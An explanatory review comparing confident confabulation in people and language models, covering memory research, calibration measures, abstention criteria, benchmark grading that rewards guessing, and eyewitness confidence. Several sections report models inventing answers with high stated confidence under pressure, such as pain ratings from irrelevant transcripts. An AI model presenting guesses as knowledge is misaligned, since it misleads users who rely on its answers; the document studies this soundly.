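# Pressure to answer and confident confabulation in people and language models

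## What confident confabulation is and how it is measured

Confabulation is giving a made-up answer as if one remembered or knew it. Neurologists and psychologists use the word for people. Computer scientists also use it for large language models, the programs that write chatbots' text, although "hallucination" is more common in that field. Both groups of researchers study what happens when a person or model lacks an answer but is under pressure to give one. Pressure to answer is anything that discourages or forbids saying "I don't know", whether an instruction, an expectation or a reward.

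In one eyewitness experiment, an interviewer asked where a man in a video was bleeding and would not accept "I don't know". The man never bled, but the witness named a part of the body anyway. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) gave language models transcripts of people reading aloud sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks" and told the models to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10. The words have nothing to do with pain, so the models, like the witness, had no basis for an answer, but several gave a score under pressure.

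### What the word covers

Doctors use "confabulation" for a symptom of damaged memory. The clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as the generation of false memories without intention to deceive, and describes patients who feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, who has memory problems from damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he also says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When the questioner asks how he could have four children after four months, Henry says he adopted them, which is also untrue. He believes this explanation, which fills the gap in his memory with something that fits what he does know.

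Bortolotti considers this sincerity essential and says that people who report what they know to be ill-grounded are lying or deceiving others. Bortolotti also quotes a slightly looser definition by Coltheart and Turner, in which someone confabulates if they lack the answer, give one instead of saying "I don't know", and do not mean to deceive.

The witness who names a place where the man bled meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, because the witness knows the answer is a guess. Eyewitness researchers call this forced confabulation. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and colleagues showed adults a video and then, in face-to-face interviews, made them knowingly invent details of what they had seen. A week later, the participants had false memories of some of those details. A guess can therefore become something close to Henry's sincere error within days. Work on police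 interviews also treats belief as central to confabulation. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* quotes a definition in which people fill gaps in memory with imaginary experiences that they believe are true. The paper also distinguishes rare spontaneous confabulation, which may have an organic cause, from provoked confabulation, which is common, usually temporary, and a normal result of trying to recall something from a weak memory trace.

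A language model's answers about its own sincerity are unreliable, so definitions of confabulation in models are based on output, but these definitions differ. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, applies the term to any false content that a system presents confidently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, restrict it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a program's chance choices. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term for a confident error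 that persists under every rephrasing of the question and every change of sampling settings, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and Kossen's definition. If some rephrasing or setting does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a category that would include the sotorasib mistake.

Both narrow senses depend on asking the speaker the same question many times. This works with a model, which can start afresh each time, but a witness remembers the last interview, so only the broad sense applies in both fields.

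A made-up answer can be true. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on missing evidence over those based on falsehood, because a person without the evidence may still be right by accident. For example, nearly half of the recordings behind the pain transcripts had the lowest rating, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right without using any evidence about anyone's pain.

### Where pressure enters

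Pressure can act before the answer, within the question, or after the answer.

An interviewer who will not accept "I don't know" puts pressure on a person before they have given any answer. A prompt does the same to a language model if it rules out abstention, which is declining to answer because one does not know. Psychologists call a test forced report if people must answer every question, and free report if they may withhold answers.

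A question can pressure someone by suggesting an answer. "Where was he bleeding?" presupposes that he was bleeding. Similarly, a user who asks a model for a rating and says the patient sounds like an eight out of ten has already supplied the answer.

After answering, the speaker receives either feedback, which is a signal that the answer was right or wrong and may be inaccurate, or a challenge, such as "Are you sure?". The speaker may then keep the answer or flip (change to another answer). Researchers call it sycophancy when a model fits its answers to what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. This can happen in response to a suggestion as well as a challenge.

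What pressure can do depends on where it enters the exchange. A demand made beforehand can lead a speaker to invent an answer instead of abstaining, but it does not supply the content of the invention, as a suggestion does. Feedback cannot add to the inventions already on record, though it can make the speaker surer of them. A challenge can lead the speaker to invent something further in defence of the first invention, as when Henry claimed his children were adopted. Real questions often combine these kinds of pressure. The bleeding question comes with a demand for an answer and contains a false presupposition, so an experimenter who wants to measure the demand's effect needs a comparison group that hears the same question and may decline to answer.

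### How many made-up answers, and how sure

Pressure may change how often a speaker makes something up, how confidently the speaker presents it, or both. When De and Pavuluri told models that a physician needed a rating at once, GPT-5.2 gave one in 43% of trials and reported an average confidence of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one in 63% of trials and reported an average confidence of 0.77. Only GPT-5.2's reported confidence would warn a nurse that the rating might be made up.

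The clearest case of added confidence in witnesses comes from feedback after they answer. In *Interviewing Witnesses*, the interviewer responded to some invented answers with "Yes" and a statement that the answer was correct, and to others with a neutral "O.K." When the interviewer confirmed the inventions, more of them became false memories, and witnesses were later more confident in those memories. Researchers therefore give special weight to initial confidence, which a witness expresses with the first answer, before any feedback or challenge.

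A confident confabulation is one stated so confidently that a listener cannot tell it from knowledge. Much of the research on models does not isolate it. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. When an error rate ignores confidence, the wrong answer "I'm not sure, but maybe Lisbon" counts the same as the wrong answer "Lisbon". Of the 24 first authors who answered the group's survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish confident error from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

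Even researchers who distinguish confident answers from unconfident ones do so differently. De and Pavuluri count an invented score as confident if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.7. Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty. A bare "3" is confident under the second rule. Under the first, it depends on a number that the model gives only if asked, and that an application may never show to its user. The second rule is closer to what a listener experiences, but the first gives a finer measurement.

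### Calibration and discrimination

A speaker's confidence helps a listener only if it indicates which answers to trust. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated speaker who claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025) apply both measures to people and language models in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, calling them metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

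Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carl each answer ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong.

| Speaker | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 90% | 70% | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Carl | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

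ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.

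Anna's calibration is perfect, but she doesn't help a listener decide which of her ten answers to act on. Carl is just as uninformative but sounds much surer, so his four wrong answers are confident errors that a listener cannot catch. Ben is a little too cautious about his right answers and far too sure of his wrong ones. His calibration error is the largest of the three, slightly above Carl's. But a listener who has learned Ben's habits can discard every answer he gives at 70% confidence and be left with only right ones. Ranking the speakers by calibration error alone would therefore put Ben last, even though he is the most useful.

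Anna's pattern also occurs outside invented examples. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a study of how people judge their own performance, points out that people who predict their success before each trial can be well calibrated on average if they give their usual success rate every time. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about language models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, saw something similar develop when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for matching its confidence to its correctness. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values that it used often, without getting better at giving low ones to its mistakes.

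Some ways of measuring confidence miss confident confabulation altogether. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes a common method in which people estimate, after a memory test, what share of the items they got right. A person who says 75% and scored 75% is calibrated, but that single estimate cannot show whether they knew which quarter was wrong. Confidence ratings for single answers can show this, but a plain correlation between the ratings and accuracy is not a reliable summary of them. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the correlation is also affected by response bias, such as a general habit of giving high ratings.

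### How a language model answers, and how to read its confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learns these probabilities by training to predict the next token in a very large body of text. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of this design, because the same prediction process can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements. Developers then train the model further on human ratings. Typically, people compare candidate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well, so the raters' tastes influence how it answers. Steyvers and Peters report evidence that people favour answers without expressions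 of uncertainty, and suggest this as a possible reason why models seldom express any. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) also note in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that reward models tend to favour high confidence.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This stated confidence tends to be high. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below one half, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on school, college and expert questions. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence varied less with difficulty than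 people's does.

Most users judge a model's confidence by the wording of its answer ("probably", "I think", or no hedge at all), but such wording is vague. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how likely an AI model seemed to think its answer was when it used various hedged phrases, and let them reply with a range. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers read high-certainty phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, so a phrase and its faithful translation may convey different degrees of confidence.

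A researcher can use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they can take the highest probability the model assigns to any of the letters A to D. Many commercial services do not expose these probabilities, so a researcher can instead ask the model the same question ten times, say, and count how often it gives its most common answer.

Terranova and colleagues compared these readings on 23 variants of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, wording and the stated number. This order did not hold when the models had to answer in their own words. The calibration error was then 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for wording, both of which are poor. Token probabilities probably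 did badly because the probability of a sentence depends on how natural the phrasing is as well as how likely the fact is. Training the models to follow instructions improved the calibration of stated numbers and wording but worsened that of token probabilities and repeated sampling.

Whether a confabulation is confident is judged by its wording and the confidence number it states, since a listener receives only these. Token probabilities are used to check for signs of doubt that the model's text left out, but the result can depend on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence rating. In eight of 20 pairings of a model with a set of questions,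 this change reversed whether token probability or the stated number was better calibrated. Anyone who argues from token probabilities that a model "knew" it was guessing has to say which prompt they came from.

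## The decision to answer or to say "I don't know"

A witness who half remembers a number plate can tell the police or keep quiet. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) divides this choice into four steps. The person retrieves the best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, compares that estimate with a criterion, and reports or withholds the answer. The criterion is the lowest probability at which the person is willing to answer, and it depends on what they would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. If nothing plausible comes to mind, the best candidate is a wild guess with an estimated probability of zero. An interviewer who refuses to accept "I don't know" in effect sets the criterion to zero, so the person reports even a wild guess.

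*The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008) lists three factors besides the criterion that affect the result: how many right answers the person can retrieve, how well their confidence separates right candidates from wrong ones, and how closely they follow that confidence when deciding what to report. A witness with a very poor memory may still know exactly which few details to trust. If free to withhold the rest, that witness will give short but entirely accurate testimony.

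Memory researchers keep two scores. Quantity is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are correct. Someone who studies 25 words and recalls 12, of which 10 were on the list, has a quantity of 40% and an accuracy of 83%. Under forced report, the person must answer every question, so the two scores are always equal.

### A worked example

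Suppose a witness has one candidate answer to each of five questions and gives these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The witness is perfectly calibrated, so these are also the true chances of being right. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the probabilities of the answers the witness reports.

| Criterion | Answers reported | Expected right | Expected wrong | Expected accuracy |
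|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced report) | 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

Forcing a witness whose criterion was 0.7 to answer every question adds one expected right answer and two expected wrong ones. Raising the criterion removes mostly wrong answers at first, but later it removes mostly right ones. Going from 0 to 0.5 removes 1.6 expected wrong answers and 0.4 expected right ones, while going from 0.7 to 0.85 removes 0.2 expected wrong answers and 0.8 expected right ones.

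All this depends on discrimination, the witness's ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. If the witness had 0.54 confidence in all five answers, much as Anna had 60% confidence in all of hers, the witness would give either all five or none, whatever the criterion.

### Free and forced report in people

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. Some students had to recall the answers and others chose from five options. All the students first answered every question, guessing where necessary, and rated the chance that each answer was right. Then they took the test again and could skip questions. A right answer now earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel for some students and ten for the rest.

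| | Forced report | Free report, error costs 1 | Free report, error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, accuracy | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Recall, quantity | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options, accuracy | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options, quantity | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

The larger penalty does not seem to have reduced the number of right answers the recall students gave, but the students who faced it had also done better on the forced test. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference across both test formats, the share of questions answered correctly was 39.1% under the larger penalty and 44.6% under the smaller.

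The students' decisions closely followed their confidence. On average, they had rated the answers they reported at 89% and the ones they withheld at 29%. A rule that each student reported an answer only if its rating reached a fixed confidence threshold fit 92% of the decisions. The threshold averaged 61% when an error cost one shekel and 84% when it cost ten. A calibrated student would have earned the most with thresholds of 50% and 91%, so the students responded to the stakes, but not strongly enough.

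Forcing people to answer produced few extra right answers. Recall students who faced the smaller penalty skipped about half the questions, answering 38% of all questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. When recall students had to answer every question, they got about 47% right and 53% wrong. Roughly five in six of the extra answers were therefore wrong, though this is approximate because the forced figures are averages for all the recall students. Earlier experiments had also found that urging people to recall more, or paying them for each right answer, led to few or no additional right answers. Koriat and Goldsmith concluded that people can readily improve what they report but not what they retrieve.

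The option to say "I don't know" helps only when people doubt their wrong answers. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On the ordinary questions, the option to skip raised accuracy from 28% to 75%. On the deceptive ones, it raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%, even though the students lost money unless at least half of their reported answers were right. The students required about the same level of confidence before answering either kind of question, but on the deceptive ones their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An interviewer who stops insisting on answers will therefore hear fewer guesses, but will still hear the errors that a witness believes.

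### Why pretraining leaves errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers attribute such errors to grading and to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed this explanation further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

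The argument about pretraining starts from the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. They then prove that

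rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the judging task. Half of the test statements are valid and half are errors drawn evenly from E, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. A model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces the error at more than twice the error's share of the test. The model can also misjudge by rejecting valid statements, which happens when it gives them too little probability. If it is calibrated, the missing probability has to go to errors. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. Pretraining tends to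 make δ small as well. A pretrained model must therefore produce errors about facts that it cannot judge.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should confabulate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Most national capitals appear in the text many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes examples of "I don't know".

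Kalai and colleagues point to follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support this relationship. But the relationship doesn't explain every confabulation. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may represent these facts poorly, just as it poorly represents the letters within words because it handles words as tokens.

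This part of the argument applies to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach the model to abstain, so OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable. The second part is about why models still guess after that training.

### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the best criterion is zero, as it is for a witness whose interviewer insists on an answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". Even that benchmark's grading instructions could score an abstention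 below a fair answer with factual errors.

Grading models only by how many questions they answer correctly can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining still earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when

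p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, p > L/(1 + L)

To make t the point at which answering starts to pay, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A criterion of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, a criterion of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a criterion of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The same arithmetic gives the Haifa students ideal criteria of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 and 10/(1 + 10) = 0.91. In the worked example, with a penalty of 3, the witness gets 1.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.8 points for reporting the two best answers and 2.7 − 3 × 2.3 = −4.2 points for reporting all five. Without a penalty, reporting all five is better, by 2.7 points to 1.7.

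Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the scoring should be stated in the question, in what they call an open-rubric evaluation. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an error lose 3 and an abstention earn 0. An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Test takers can adjust to the penalty only if they know it. Stating it also lets an evaluator ask the same questions at several penalties and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

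When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, somewhat more than among the students' extra answers under forced report. GPT-5-mini gave slightly more right answers than o4-mini on the open-rubric test, which suggests that it scored lower on the standard test because it abstained rather than because it had less knowledge.

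They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the standard test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the share of right answers for all four models. Grok 4's share fell from 49% to 36%. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The comparison is less informative at zero penalty, because there the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that chose the better of the two answers and never abstained.

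### Do language models use a criterion?

The penalty rule shows when abstaining is the better choice, but a language model might abstain for reasons unrelated to its confidence, such as a topic that often goes with refusals in its training data. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence drives abstention in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. They first asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain and recorded the probability of each chosen answer. Then they repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of alternatives such as the question's topic and type. They also told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, and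 abstention changed when they varied the threshold.

The researchers also changed Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made Gemma abstain less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more often. However, they derived the pattern from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain and not only the confidence behind it, which weakens the evidence that confidence affects abstention. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

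In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Like the students with the deceptive questions, a model may therefore rely on confidence that is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

### A lower criterion or higher confidence

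In both accounts, a demand for an answer lowers the criterion. The speaker then gives answers they would otherwise have withheld, and most of these are wrong. But the demand gives the speaker no reason to be more confident in any of them, so the average confidence of the reported answers should fall. In the worked example, it falls from 0.85 at a criterion of 0.7 to 0.54 under forced report. Consistent with this, when the Haifa students had to answer every question, they gave low confidence ratings to most of the answers they would later withhold.

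A listener who hears those ratings can discount the guesses, so a lower criterion doesn't explain confident confabulation by itself. The speaker's confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy, as with Sydney, the form of the answer may leave no room for doubt, or something may have made the speaker more confident. A lower criterion alone would produce unconfident pain ratings like GPT-5.2's, but not confident ones like Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

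We can't tell from the number of errors whether pressure lowered the criterion or raised confidence. Suppose the witness with five answers becomes more confident in each by 0.2 (up to a maximum of 1), though none is more likely to be right. With the criterion still at 0.7, the witness now reports the third answer, because confidence in it has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. The witness would have reported the same three answers if confidence had stayed the same and the criterion had dropped to 0.5. But the listener would then have heard that the third answer was 60% certain rather than 80%.

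This ambiguity is central to a dispute about how to measure the decision. Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, gave people questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and took away either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. Higham also collected their best guesses for the questions they skipped and analysed the results with type-2 signal detection theory, which treats a person's own right answers as signals and the wrong ones as noise. As Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013) explain in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, the hit rate is the share of right candidates that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong candidates that the person reports. The usual measure of discrimination is

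d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. In the worked example, a criterion of 0.7 gives a hit rate of 1.7/2.7, or 63%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.3/2.3, or 13%. A criterion of 0.5 gives 85% and 30%. Both pairs produce a d′ of about 1.5, so the method correctly finds that the criterion moved while discrimination hardly changed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies the same measure to language models, with a "yes" from the model when asked whether it was right taking the place of a reported answer.

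Higham's results fitted overlapping bell curves better than they fitted the traditional assumption behind penalty marking, that people either know an answer or guess blindly. This supports both theories' assumption that people hold answers with different degrees of confidence and report the stronger ones. The theories differ in how they treat changes in confidence. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, objected that Higham's measures would record a general rise in confidence as a lower criterion. Koriat and Goldsmith's method avoids this error because it estimates the criterion from the person's own confidence ratings. Its weakness is that people may change how they use the rating scale without feeling more or less sure.

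Higham's second experiment shows how hard it can be to detect the difference. Some participants received feedback on whether their answers were right, and Higham thought this changed how they used the scale. Goldsmith found it more plausible that the feedback made them less confident, and that they then relaxed their criterion to avoid skipping too many questions. The study did not report average confidence ratings, which might have helped settle the matter.

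For research on pressure, Goldsmith's objection matters more than the choice of statistic. An experimenter who records only whether people answer cannot separate the two effects. Separating them requires a confidence rating for every candidate answer, including the ones people would withhold. The same applies to language models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for them, cautions that a model's choice to keep or withdraw an answer may reflect its response style as much as its ability to spot errors.

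### How much the incentives explain

Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and their survey shows that such grading is common. The claim that models guess because of this grading is still an inference, because their experiments compare already trained models under different instructions and never train the same model under two grading schemes. GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, also shows that developers can release a model that a right-or-wrong leaderboard would penalize.

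*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but also blames raters' preference for confident answers, which reward models inherit. The two incentives should have different effects. A benchmark that checks only whether an answer is right rewards the model for answering but does not further reward it for sounding sure, while a preference for confident wording rewards sounding sure even when the model would have answered anyway. The grading argument therefore better explains how often models guess than how confidently they do it.

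Stating the penalty also doesn't make a model good at judging its own answers. Without the safeguard, all four models in the open-rubric experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but they overestimated how often they were right.

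Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state how sure they want a model to be, so ordinary prompts are more realistic than open rubrics. They also note that their scoring does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess Lisbon". This is a serious gap, because a calibrated speaker who is forced to answer gives a hedged guess. Scoring stated confidence would not fill the gap by itself because, as they point out, a model that confabulated every answer and gave each a confidence of 0% would have no calibration error.

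People do not adjust perfectly to penalties either. Arnold and colleagues describe psychology students who skipped 25% of the questions in exams with penalties for errors, although skipping about 10% would have given them the best scores. Some of this caution may have come from a small bonus the students received for correct answers they chose not to count. Seeing their marks on the first two exams did not make them skip fewer questions on the third. In new experiments, people's scores improved when Arnold and colleagues told them after a test how many answers they should have withheld and asked them to revise their choices.

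## When an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy

A police lineup is a memory test that the witness may decline to answer. In the United States it usually consists of six photographs. One shows the suspect, whom the police think may have committed the crime, and the other five show fillers, who look similar and whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by picking nobody. Police know at once that a filler pick is an error, and it endangers no one. If the witness picks an innocent suspect, nobody in the room can tell that it was a mistake.

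### Why courts came to distrust confidence

By early 2017, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). Nearly all of these witnesses were certain when they testified. Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, showed no doubt in court in 1985 when she named Ronald Cotton as her attacker, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. But when Thompson first picked Cotton from a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her low confidence then was a fair warning that she might be wrong, but it grew later, after encouragement from the police.

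Early laboratory research suggested that even initial confidence was of little use for judging accuracy. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, see a lineup that may or may not include the culprit, and rate their confidence in their decision. Studies in the 1970s mostly found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2. In 1995, a review by Sporer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone, but other researchers often cited it as evidence of a weak relationship. Courts followed the research. Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges in 2005 not to tell jurors they could consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

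### What a correlation leaves out

Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 witnesses each pick someone from a lineup. Fifty say they are 60% sure, and 30 of them are right. The other fifty say they are 80% sure, and 40 of them are right. Every stated number is exactly correct, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.22. If half the witnesses had said 10% and half 90%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation would have been 0.80. For calibrated witnesses,

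correlation = standard deviation of confidence ÷ standard deviation of accuracy

where accuracy is 1 for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one. The result therefore depends on how widely the witnesses' confidence happens to vary.

The figure of 0.22 is correct. Confidence of 60% or 80% does a poor job of sorting these 100 witnesses into right and wrong. But a juror hearing one witness wants to know how often witnesses with that level of confidence are right. A plot of accuracy at each confidence level shows this. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify. Yet witnesses who were 0–20% confident in their pick were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 85% of the time.

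Wixted and Wells made a further change. Prosecutors don't charge fillers, so jurors only ever hear from witnesses who picked the suspect. Wixted and Wells therefore left filler picks out and calculated, for each level of confidence,

accuracy = picks of guilty suspects ÷ (picks of guilty suspects + picks of innocent suspects)

Most experiments had not designated an innocent suspect, so the researchers estimated how often one would have been picked by dividing all picks from lineups without the culprit by the number of people in the lineup. Suppose witnesses looking at eight-person lineups make 80 confident picks of the culprit and 80 confident picks from lineups without the culprit. If every pick counts, they are right 50% of the time. But only about 10 of the 80 wrong picks would have landed on the suspect, so the accuracy of suspect picks is 80/90, or 89%. The witnesses' memories are the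 same in both calculations, but the second leaves out the roughly 70 wrong picks that landed on fillers.

Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale. When witnesses picked a suspect with 90–100% confidence, the suspect was guilty 97.1% of the time, and no study fell below 94%. At 0–20% confidence, the figure was 63.7%, not far above the 50% expected from random picking. They also tried to replot the 30 experiments behind the 1995 review, but data survived for only three. In those three, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, close to the review's 0.41, but the most confident suspect picks were right 97% of the time and the least confident 61%.

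Their explanation comes from signal detection theory. Each face in the lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the witness needs a stronger match to make a confident pick than a hesitant one. Innocent people's faces rarely match that strongly, so most confident picks are right. In their illustration, witnesses confidently pick the culprit in 37% of the lineups that contain him and confidently pick an innocent person in 2% of the lineups that do not. For low-confidence picks, the figures are 13% and 9%.

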